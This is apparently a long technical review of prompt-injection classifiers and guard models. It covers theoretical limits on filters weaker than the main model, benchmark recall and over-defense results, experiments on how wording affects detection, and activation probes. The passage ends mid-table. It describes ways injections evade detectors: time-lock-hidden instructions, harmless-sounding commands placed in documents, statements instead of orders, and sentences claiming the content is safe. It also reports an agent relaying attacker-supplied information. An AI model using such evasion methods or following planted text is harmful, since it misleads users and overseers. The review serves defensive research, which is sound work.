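In Searle's account, a listener works out a sentence's indirect meaning from its literal meaning, shared background knowledge, and the assumption that the speaker is being cooperative. A classifier therefore needs some of the same context to identify a sentence's function as it needs to identify an attack. "Ana needs the report by noon" might record a deadline in meeting minutes, but it might be a request in a message to an assistant that can send email.

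The wording of a text can still be useful evidence of an injection. Akinrele and Gowda note that language models may treat text as authoritative because of its wording, regardless of its source. If commanding language makes the main model more likely to comply, attackers have a reason to use it, and a classifier that recognizes it will catch some of their attacks. Experiments are needed to measure how much a change of wording affects an actual classifier's output.

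### Filters weaker than the main model

Even with all the relevant context, a filter might lack the computing power to use it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that try to block every prompt that would make a language model produce harmful output. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings, as is normally true of a small guardrail classifier.

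Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and an efficient way to produce malicious prompts for it, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Any such filter would flag nearly the same share of both. If its false-positive rate were 1%, its recall would be about 1%, and its ROC-AUC would be close to 0.5, the same as guessing.

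The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without doing a set amount of computation. The best-known design, from 1996, requires a long series of squarings in which each step depends on the last, so extra processors don't help. The sender has a secret shortcut. If opening a puzzle takes a billion steps, a model that can perform two billion can recover the instruction inside, but a filter limited to ten million can't detect that there is one. Cryptographers haven't proved that such puzzles are secure, but no one is known to have found a general shortcut for the 1996 design on ordinary computers.

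Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result for filters with more computing power than the model. Such a filter may still fail if the model shares a secret key with malicious users or has a public key that they can use. The proofs need only standard cryptographic assumptions: one-way functions for the shared secret and public-key encryption for the public key. But they require a model that actively helps the attackers.

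The main theorem establishes that a model with this weakness exists, but not that every model has it. The model in the proof searches its input for a puzzle, opens it and follows whatever it finds inside. Ball and colleagues concede that this behavior is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The theorem is a good reason to doubt any promise that an external filter will stop every attack on every model, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many attacks a filter will miss.

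Ordinary prompt injections differ from the attack in the theorem. The attacker needs text that an existing main model will act on, and commercial models have no built-in routine for opening time-lock puzzles. Many injections are written in plain language, which a small model can also process. The theorem also concerns a model that its operator doesn't trust, while the usual target of prompt injection is a model built to do what the operator wants.

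The main theorem doesn't cover a general model as large as the main model, but screening every text with one would lose the savings that make small classifiers attractive. Ball and colleagues add that a filter this capable would also need to be made safe. The theorem doesn't cover probes such as those in BASIS either, because they measure the main model's internal computations, but this exemption doesn't prove that probes work.

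A gap in ability between the classifier and the agent can have a similar effect without any cryptography. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may understand languages or encodings that a detector such as DeBERTa doesn't. A developer can narrow this gap by training the classifier on more languages. An operator could instead block whatever the classifier can't read, but this would also shut out legitimate users who write in those languages.

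## Benchmark tests: attacks caught and harmless text blocked

Researchers measure how often a classifier is wrong by running it on texts that people have already labeled as attacks or harmless. The result depends heavily on the choice of texts. Meta measured a recall of 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2, while Shire and Kim measured 36.9% for the same model.

### Meta's own tests

hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* is a copy of the card that Meta wrote for both sizes of the model. It lists these results for English jailbreaks:

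| Model | ROC-AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The first version caught about one attack in five when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, despite its high area under the curve of 0.987.

Meta used a private benchmark built from datasets it kept out of the training data. This is a fairer test than using datasets the models were trained on, but outsiders can't inspect the labels or repeat the measurement. On a machine-translated version of the benchmark, the area under the curve was 0.995 for the 86M model and 0.942 for the 22M model. The smaller model uses an English encoder because no multilingual version exists.

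Meta also compared detectors in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks while reading text that may contain injections. It allowed each detector's false alarms to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3% and measured the share of attacks prevented. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% and the smaller 78.4%, compared with 22.2% for Protect AI's detector and 13.5% for deepset's. The first Prompt Guard prevented 67.6%, which was much closer to its successor's results than in the jailbreak test.

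### How Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench has a main collection of 35,000 English prompts and five smaller "stress sets", most of which test a particular weakness. Shire and Kim took attacks from three public datasets and added paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Most of the harmless prompts are paraphrases of requests in four public collections. Shire and Kim split the main collection into 27,093 prompts for training, 3,989 for setting thresholds and 3,918 for the main test, which contains 2,070 attacks and 1,848 harmless prompts. They kept all paraphrases of the same original in the same part. Otherwise, a detector could have scored well by recognizing close copies of its training examples.

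They trained three detectors on this material: DeBERTa, a smaller encoder called DistilBERT, and a logistic regression that adds up weights for single words and word pairs. They trained each one five times and averaged the results. They also ran four existing models unmodified: Protect AI's second detector, a public detector called DeBERTa-PI, Prompt Guard 2 86M, and Llama Guard 3-1B, a Meta model that screens for harmful content in general. A list of keyword rules served as a baseline.

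One stress set consists of 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behavior of language models. Shire and Kim selected 872 by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. One prompt, for example, is a request for help with a system prompt that resists hijacking. Two annotators judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless and agreed on 199.

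With every threshold at 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | F1, main test | False positives, public collections | False positives, written prompts | False positives, all 1,472 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 40.9% |
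| Protect AI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 18.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% |
| Keyword rules | 0.067 | – | – | 22.9% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test. But it blocked almost a third of the security-related prompts from public collections, which an operator would not have known from the main test alone.

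The keyword rules caught 3.5% of attacks in the main test and raised no false alarms there, but they flagged 337 of the 1,472 security-related prompts. Discussions of attacks use many of the same words as attacks. In the logistic regression, words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden" had some of the largest weights in favor of an attack. Terms associated with overriding instructions also appeared in 22.7% of the harmless prompts from public collections.

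Besides vocabulary, explicit instructions were also associated with false positives. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to adopt a persona, and 24.7% of the others. Its false-positive rate was 37.0% on prompts from one collection and 4.7% on those from another, and the difference in instructions explained only part of this gap.

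Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections makes over-defense worse. The results for their own detectors and DeBERTa-PI fit that explanation. Protect AI's detector fits less well, since its false-positive rate on the public prompts was slightly lower than Prompt Guard 2's.

Another stress set covers medicine, law, finance and computer code. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% in code, where it rarely flagged harmless text. In law, it flagged about 25% of harmless texts, although this rate varied greatly between training runs. A single F1 score for all four fields would not distinguish the missed attacks in code from the blocked harmless texts in law.

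Changing the format of prompts caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts from the security-related set and put each into three new formats. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% when the prompt was inside a JSON record, a common format for tool results, and 91.8% when it followed a prefix that looked like a system prompt. These are extreme cases because the prompts already resembled attacks. An official-looking prefix might also make a reader doubt that the text is harmless.

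### Stricter thresholds and extra training

An operator could try to reduce over-defense by raising the threshold. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. None of their three trained detectors had such a threshold in any of the five training runs. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%.

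Much of this happens because DeBERTa's scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. In one run, it gave 32.1% of the security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. Raising the threshold above the scores of the high-scoring harmless prompts also lets many attacks through. Rescaling the scores to make them better estimates of probability doesn't help, because it leaves the texts in the same order.

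A finer search might have found a somewhat better threshold. Shire and Kim chose thresholds on their validation data in steps of 0.002. If they used the same steps here, they couldn't have separated a score of 0.9985 from one of 0.9999, and confident classifiers can give many texts scores in that range.

They didn't do this search for Prompt Guard 2, because they treated it as returning only labels, although Meta's example code returns a score. Protect AI's detector met the 10% limit at a threshold of 0.5, but its F1 was too low. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raised F1 only to 0.929 and raised false positives on the whole security-related set from 21.6% to 32.2%.

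Shire and Kim also tried retraining DeBERTa and DistilBERT with 419 extra harmless prompts containing security-related language. The effect depended on where the test prompts came from:

| Detector | Written prompts, before and after | Public collections, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The extra examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that resembled them but had little effect on false alarms for other prompts. F1 in the main test barely changed, but it fell slightly on the four specialist fields. Varying the number of extra examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts, so the number probably wasn't the problem. Examples taken from the public collections themselves might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test this.

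### NotInject and PIGuard: trigger words in harmless text

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, had already built a test for one likely cause of over-defense, a detector's reliance on particular words. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is a word's rank in the harmless set and R_m its rank in the malicious one. A large difference means that the word is much more prominent in attacks. After GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers had removed irrelevant words, 113 remained. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of these trigger words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. Li and Liu checked all 339 by hand and called the set NotInject.

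In one example, a programmer asks whether it's safe to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's second detector gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and labeled the question an injection.

They compared false positives on NotInject with recall and false positives on other public test sets:

| Detector | False positives, NotInject | False positives, other harmless text | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
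| First Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI, second version | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to detect injections | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Accuracy on NotInject means little without recall on attacks, because every sentence in the set is harmless and a detector that never flagged anything would be 100% accurate. Llama Guard 3 comes close to that accuracy, but it missed more than 70% of attacks. For the same reason, the 50% expected from guessing is a poor baseline for Protect AI's accuracy of 57%, though Li and Liu use it.

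InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, is Li and Liu's own detector, a DeBERTa model trained on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Li and Liu trained the model once, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the model from scratch.

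False positives on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. A standard method for making models rely less on individual words reduced false positives by almost as much, but recall dropped to 65.5%. InjecGuard came close to GPT-4o's results and took about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with nearly 8 seconds for GPT-4o.

Shire and Kim's retraining experiment is a reason to be cautious about this gain. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the 1,000 extra texts and NotInject, following similar instructions, so InjecGuard may have improved most on that kind of text. Its false positives on other harmless text also fell, but much less, from 18.6% to 14.3%.

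Some newer guard models flag few of the harmless sentences in NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard's false-positive rate rose from 0.9% on sentences with one trigger word to 2.7% on those with three, and Granite's rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, and ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 sentences. As with Llama Guard 3, these low rates don't show how many injections the models would catch.

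NotInject consists of isolated sentences, and Li and Liu acknowledge that it may understate over-defense in specialized fields such as medicine and finance. In *CAPTURE* (2025), Kholkar and Ahuja put trigger words into harmless requests to particular applications, such as a programming assistant or a film guide. They found that existing detectors missed attacks and blocked harmless requests at high rates. Long documents can cause false positives even without trigger words. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates on long harmless texts for three detectors, including one that, like BASIS, uses a language model's attention.

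### Why Prompt Guard 2's results differ so much

Meta counted different things as attacks than Shire and Kim did. Meta's card limits the label "malicious" to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues also list attempts to give the model a deceptive role, as well as text formatted to imitate the application's own prompts.

Direct overrides make up 29% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench, and role-play attacks another 15%. The rest include false claims about the context, attempts to extract protected information, instructions planted in tool results, and encoded text. A detector that caught every direct override and nothing else would have a recall of about 0.29, and catching every role-play attack as well would raise it to 0.44. Prompt Guard 2's recall was 0.369, so it may have caught most of the attacks that Meta designed it to detect. This is a guess, because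 Shire and Kim published recall for each kind of attack only for the detectors they had trained.

Results on other public data show the same pattern. The mozilla.ai page *Prompt Guard* reports that Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 97.3% on attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Its F1 was only 0.235 on data from deepset, which counts much more than explicit overrides as injections.

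The threshold matters too. Meta set it to give a 1% false-positive rate, while Shire and Kim left it at 0.5. Their published recall and F1 imply that Prompt Guard 2 caught 764 of the 2,070 attacks and raised one false alarm among the 1,848 harmless prompts, because

F1 = 2 × 764 / (2 × 764 + 1 + 1,306) = 0.539

where 1,306 is the number of missed attacks. One false alarm is a rate of about 0.05%, far below Meta's 1%. An operator willing to accept 1% could lower the threshold and would probably catch more attacks, but nobody can tell how many more from these figures. The cost would fall mainly on people who write about security, since Prompt Guard 2 already flags 15.2% of the harder harmless prompts at 0.5.

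Distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the text it later screens, is easiest to see in results for the first Prompt Guard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's tests of this classifier on several datasets, two of which came from the same distribution as the training data. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) cites a recall of 71% at a 1% false-positive rate from Meta's evaluations, but reports 12.8% at almost the same rate on its own data. Meta's later private benchmark gave 21.2%. The choice of threshold can't explain these differences, because each threshold gave a false-positive rate of about 1%.

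The choice of label could explain some of these differences. Jacob and colleagues noticed that the first version labeled even a greeting as an injection, so they followed the developers' advice and counted only its jailbreak label as an attack. They found a false-positive rate of 2.9% at a threshold of 0.5, whereas Li and Liu reported 73.2% on ordinary harmless text. Li and Liu probably counted both the injection and jailbreak labels as attacks.

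This would also explain much of the improvement in the second version, which has no injection label. On NotInject, mozilla.ai measured a false-positive rate of 3.2% for the second version, while Li and Liu measured 99.1% for the first. mozilla.ai seems to have tested only some of NotInject's 339 sentences, because no whole number of errors out of 339 gives its exact figure.

### PromptShield: recall at very low false-positive rates

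Most tests report accuracy or F1 at a single threshold. Jacob and colleagues wanted to know how well a detector would work for a company such as OpenAI that screened all the requests to its models. Attacks are very rare in such traffic, so the team measured recall at false-positive rates from 1% down to 0.05%.

The PromptShield benchmark separates chat messages from requests that an application builds by joining its own prompt to outside data. It labels all chat messages harmless, on the grounds that users are unlikely to attack themselves and there is no application prompt to override. Attacks occur only in the application requests. Some attacks add an unrelated task to the data without telling the model to ignore anything, so they fall outside Prompt Guard 2's definition of malicious.

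Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, on 20,000 examples and tested it on about 24,000 from different datasets. They used different linking phrases for the attacks in each part, so that the detector couldn't succeed by memorizing the phrases. The main results were:

| Detector | Parameters | ROC-AUC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
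| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| First Prompt Guard | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Protect AI, second version | 184 million | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the largest PromptShield model still caught 47.5% of attacks, while the DeBERTa version had no usable threshold. The first Prompt Guard needed a threshold of 0.99988 to lower its false-positive rate to about 1%. It had a larger area under the curve than InjecGuard but caught fewer attacks at that false-positive rate.

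Larger models clearly tended to catch more attacks, but not always. At a 1% false-positive rate, a model with 61 million parameters caught 7.6% of attacks. FLAN-T5-base, a Google model with 223 million parameters, caught 70.7%, more than either a 751-million-parameter model from the same family or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best by a wide margin, but it does roughly 90 times as much arithmetic per token as Prompt Guard's 86-million-parameter encoder, so using it gives up much of the computational advantage of screening with a small model.

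Results also depended on the training data. With 1,000 training examples instead of 20,000, the largest model's recall at 1% fell from 94.8% to 62.0%. Leaving chat messages out of the training set raised its false-positive rate on chat from 0.06% to 0.32% at the strictest threshold, but it also raised recall on the application requests from 53.7% to 70.9%. A developer who screens only one application's requests might therefore prefer a detector trained without chat.

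The comparison favors PromptShield to some extent. Jacob and colleagues trained it on the same general kinds of attack that appear in the test, while its competitors were trained on other data. They also used the test data to choose every detector's threshold. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data, since an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing future traffic, so the actual false-positive rate may differ from the intended one.

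### Limits of a fixed test

Benchmarks count a detection as correct if the flagged text is labeled "attack", whether or not the attack would have worked. When Jacob and colleagues tried 200 of their injections on four language models, between 43% and 59% succeeded, depending on the model. Recall would overstate a classifier's benefit if the classifier mostly caught attacks that the main model would have ignored, and understate it if the classifier mostly caught attacks that would have worked. Measuring the benefit requires running the main model with and without the classifier.

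The attackers in these tests also can't learn from failed attempts. Shire and Kim assume that an attacker gets no feedback from the detector, and Jacob and colleagues left out computer-optimized attacks because they take a lot of resources to produce. So even 97.5% recall on a fixed list of attacks doesn't resolve Willison's objection that attackers will search for whatever gets through.

Both benchmarks test only single messages, not attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. PIDS-Bench is entirely in English, and PromptShield leaves out tool calls, although tool results are a major route for indirect injection. A test on public data may also be too easy if the detector was trained on it. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 partly on open datasets that its model card doesn't name, so outsiders can't check whether they overlap with the benchmarks.

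Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure on sets of this size. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless texts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the usual 95% limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2's one false alarm among 1,848 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million texts. That estimate applies only to text like the benchmark's, so an operator needs a large sample of harmless text from their own application.

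## Experiments on wording: whether detectors recognize commands

Most injections contain a command, and many also name something harmful, such as a scam, or use phrases typical of attacks. These features usually occur together in test data, so a detector could score well on a benchmark by responding to any of them, and the score wouldn't show which. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one feature at a time.

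### Commands that sound harmless

Md Anas Biswas tried this in *Confidently Wrong* with Protect AI's second detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Some of the commands in the experiment asked for something harmful. Others sounded harmless and only changed how the main model would answer, for example by making it reply in another language. Each detector scored the commands by themselves and again inside ordinary documents. The average scores were:

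| Detector | Sounds harmless, alone | Sounds harmless, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A harmless-sounding command planted in a document is still an indirect injection, because it replaces what the user asked for. All three detectors gave such commands very low scores, which Biswas attributes to two separate causes.

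Prompt Guard 2 shows "payload blindness", where the payload is whatever the command tells the model to do. The 86M model scored harmful commands higher than harmless-sounding ones, which scored almost zero even when they stood alone. Protect AI's detector shows "context camouflage". It often recognized a harmless-sounding command by itself, but putting the command in an ordinary document cut the average score by a factor of seven. Length was not the cause, because meaningless padding raised this detector's score while a coherent document of the same length lowered it. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero with either kind of surrounding text.

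Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to planted instructions. This conclusion fits Prompt Guard 2 86M better than Protect AI's detector, which scored harmless-sounding commands more than twice as high as harmful ones when the commands stood alone.

To count misses, Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's public dataset, which put all three thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. The detectors then screened 150 harmless-sounding injections in documents and 778 documents without injections:

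| Detector | Injections flagged | Harmless documents flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.585 |

Protect AI's detector flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the injections, so it did worse than guessing. When Biswas reset the detectors' thresholds to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, the share of injections they missed rose to 99.3%, 96.0% and 100%.

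At the original thresholds, the same detectors did much better on standalone jailbreak prompts, each catching at least 86%. The 86M model also caught 78% of injections that inserted scams or misinformation into documents, but Protect AI's detector caught only 35% of these and the 22M model 10%.

Biswas also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as its score. Qwen missed 80.5% of the harmless-sounding injections, but its ROC-AUC on them was 0.909. *Confidently Wrong* therefore also distinguishes failures of discrimination from failures of calibration. The small classifiers failed to discriminate because they gave injections and harmless documents such similar scores that no threshold could separate them. Qwen's scores did separate the two, but the threshold chosen on deepset's prompts was too high for documents.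 An operator could lower that threshold, since Qwen flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, but the small classifiers would need different training.

Many of the missed commands worked. Biswas gave all 210 injections, harmful and harmless-sounding, to two small Qwen models that had no other defense, and 41% succeeded against one and 43% against the other. Injections missed by Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 2 86M succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so a low score didn't mean that the main model was more likely to ignore the command.

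The low scores also make it less useful to send uncertain cases to a larger model or a person, as Akinrele and Gowda suggest. The average score of the missed attacks was only about 0.001 to 0.007, so they wouldn't look uncertain. Biswas measures confidence in these errors as the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks, where p is the score, and reports values of 0.99 or more throughout. The thresholds partly explain these high values. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack has a p below 0.004, so the average must be above 0.996.

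These results come from a single collection of indirect attacks, BIPIA, and Biswas always put the command at the end of the document. The combined texts were short, with a median of 19 tokens, whereas agents often read long emails and web pages.

### Phrases that challenge the application's instructions

Another of Biswas's experiments gives a better idea of what the small classifiers do recognize. Biswas took about 210 malicious texts and added a sentence to each, addressed to the detector, saying that the content was safe. The share of attacks missed rose from 70.8% to 80.9% for Qwen, but fell from 55.7% to 4.3% for Prompt Guard 2 86M and from 68.1% to 18.6% for Protect AI's detector.

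Qwen sometimes obeyed the added sentence, while the other two detectors scored the text as more like an attack. The sentence didn't mention anything harmful, so harmful content can't be the only thing that raises Prompt Guard 2's score. The model seems to react to language meant to influence an AI system, which is close to what Meta trained it to find. The added sentence combined a command, a claim about safety and a reference to the detector, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

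Akinrele and Gowda built a detector from hand-written rules for this kind of language, so a person can see where each score comes from. They call the result the Instruction Boundary Violation Score. Each rule that matches adds a fixed weight:

| What the text does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tries to cancel or replace earlier instructions | 3.6 |
| Imitates a system or developer message | 3.1 |
| Uses encoding or tries to avoid detection | 2.8 |
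| Gives risky instructions about tools | 1.8 |
| Assigns the model a new role | 1.2 |
| Mentions a harmful subject, such as malware | 0.9 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 0.4 |

A text that cancels earlier instructions and assigns a new role scores 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8. Some combinations add extra points. A text that both cancels instructions and uses encoding gets an extra 2.0, for a total of 3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4. The score falls by 1.0 if the text merely discusses system prompts or prompt injection, and by 1.2 if it appears to be for research or teaching, but only when there is no sign of an override, evasion or harm.

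Harmful content adds little to the score in this system. One of Akinrele and Gowda's examples, a request for instructions on breaking into a computer with a known exploit, scores only 0.9. Commands alone add even less. General instructions to use a tool add nothing unless the text also contains an override, evasion or harm, and an ordinary request to forward a file wouldn't match any rule. The score measures whether a text challenges the application's instructions, so the harmless-sounding commands in Biswas's experiment would mostly get low scores here too.

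Akinrele and Gowda compared these structural signals with word-frequency models and fine-tuned encoders on several kinds of data. The encoders did best overall, though no detector was best on every kind of data. Combining the signals with the output of one encoder, RoBERTa, modestly improved results in some tests, including detection at low false-positive rates in harder ones. The small gain suggests that the encoder had already learned much of what the signals capture.

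### Searching for imperatives

A more literal way to find commands is to analyze the grammar of each sentence. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this on a system that summarizes political opinions. Groups of British participants had answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and a language model wrote a consensus statement from their answers. In the attacks, one participant's answer contained an instruction to make the statement favor a particular view or ignore the others.

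The grammatical detector uses spaCy, an open-source program that identifies the role of each word in a sentence. Seven rules then look for imperatives:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| The main verb has no subject | "Leave the UK." |
| Another verb is joined to an imperative | "Cut taxes and build homes." |
| The sentence begins with "let's" or "let us" | "Let's do this together." |
| A verb follows "please" | "Please fund the arts." |
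| The sentence begins with "do not" | "Do not raise the pension age." |
| The verb has a subject but no modal, such as "should" or "must" | "You stop that." |
| The form of the verb suggests a less typical command | "Fix this." |

The detector labels a text as an injection if it finds more than one imperative.

These rules are a poor fit for political debate, where people often express opinions as demands. "Cut taxes and build homes" contains two imperatives, so it would count as an injection, even though the writer is addressing the government. The rule for verbs with a subject is broader still and, taken literally, also matches "You pay more and get less", which is a complaint. Requiring two imperatives avoids flagging a single slogan, but it also misses an injection that consists of one command. The system deletes flagged opinions, so a false alarm would silence a sincere participant.

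Gudiño-Rosero compared the parser with two language models built for screening. gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, reasons about whether a text breaks a written policy. Qwen3Guard has a fixed set of categories, including jailbreaks. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 99.31% of the injections and none of the real opinions, substantially outperforming both the parser and Qwen3Guard.

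Its policy allows participants to use imperative or emotional language if they don't ask the model to change the consensus, but forbids them from mentioning the AI or telling it what to do. The screening model therefore has to determine whom a sentence addresses and what the writer wants to change, which a parser that only identifies imperatives can't do.

The test was fairly easy for a model with such a policy. The research team had written 40 injection texts and adapted them to each topic, and the policy described the same kinds of manipulation. Participants in a debate about Scotland also have no good reason to give the AI instructions, so banning all instructions would rarely block a legitimate comment there, though it would be much more disruptive in an office inbox.

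Even nearly perfect detection left many distorted summaries. Gudiño-Rosero measured how often an attack changed the consensus statement's position, for example from agreement to disagreement or ambiguity. Deleting the flagged texts reduced this rate from 57.9% to 47.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The model was also bad at counting opinions to find the majority, which probably explains most of the remaining errors. Summarizing each opinion in a fixed format lowered the rate to 41.6%, and training the model to count the positions before writing lowered it to 20.2%.

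### Orders and statements

A detector that recognizes only orders may still be useful if main models tend to follow orders more than other kinds of attack. Gudiño-Rosero tried five styles of attack on seven language models: direct orders, emotional appeals, false claims of expert support, made-up statistics, and attempts to make the model report that agreement was impossible. The orders and the claims of impossibility changed the consensus most often, which suggests that attackers have a reason to use commanding language. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because the styles also differed in their arguments and intended results, and a published example of the impossibility style is also an order.

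Evidence from a more capable agent suggests the opposite. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 120 attack scenarios to test personal assistants that could read email, browse the web, edit files and run programs. They examined three scenarios more closely to find out why Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rejected some web injections and accepted others. In each, the agent visited a page designed to look like an official compliance alert. Two alerts ordered the agent to change a record, and the third stated that there was a discrepancy.

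The researchers counted the checks that the agent made on its own initiative, such as comparing the alert with local files and messages:

| Wording | Defenses that responded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 4 of 4 | The agent left the record unchanged |
| Order | 5 of 5 | The agent rejected the alert but repeated the attacker's value in its warning |
| Statement | 0 of 5 | The agent reported the false information as fact |

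Each number in the middle column is a count of defenses within one case, not of repeated attacks, so the evidence consists of one model and three cases. Wei and colleagues classify the second case as a partial compromise because the agent disclosed the attacker's value, even though all five defenses responded.

They conclude that the wording made the difference, since the pages looked alike and arrived in the same way. But the alerts concerned different records and required different actions. Obeying an order meant editing a record, while accepting the statement only meant including it in a report the user had asked for. An agent might reasonably be more careful about the first than the second, regardless of the wording. A better test would use an order and a statement about the same record, leading to the same action, and repeat both across many cases and models.

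This was also a test of an agent's own caution, not of a separate classifier, but there is some evidence that classifiers have similar difficulty. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites WAInjectBench, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on web agents, on which existing detectors did substantially worse when attacks contained no explicit instructions or visible alterations. Such a text contains little that a detector trained to find commands could recognize. The only sign of an attack may be that the statement is false, and checking that requires information from outside the text.

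### What activation probes detect

Probes of the main model's internal computations, such as those in BASIS, might be better suited to finding commands because they can detect how the model itself has interpreted a sentence. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, to find out whether each method detected that an injection was present or that it had succeeded.

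PIShield trains a probe on the vector for the last token of the prompt, using examples with and without injections. Gupta and Tembey trained a detector on the output of J-Lens, a research tool from Anthropic that translates a model's internal vectors into words the model might be about to use. Attention Tracker measures how much certain attention heads shift their attention away from the user's instruction when there is an injection. A role probe estimates how much the planted text resembles a system message in the model's internal representation. Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect whether an agent has just read an injection, regardless of what it does next.

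For each model, there were 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. A language model judged from each response whether the main model had followed the planted instruction. Gupta and Tembey then calculated a separate ROC-AUC for successful and unsuccessful attacks, comparing each group with the same harmless prompts:

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
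|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
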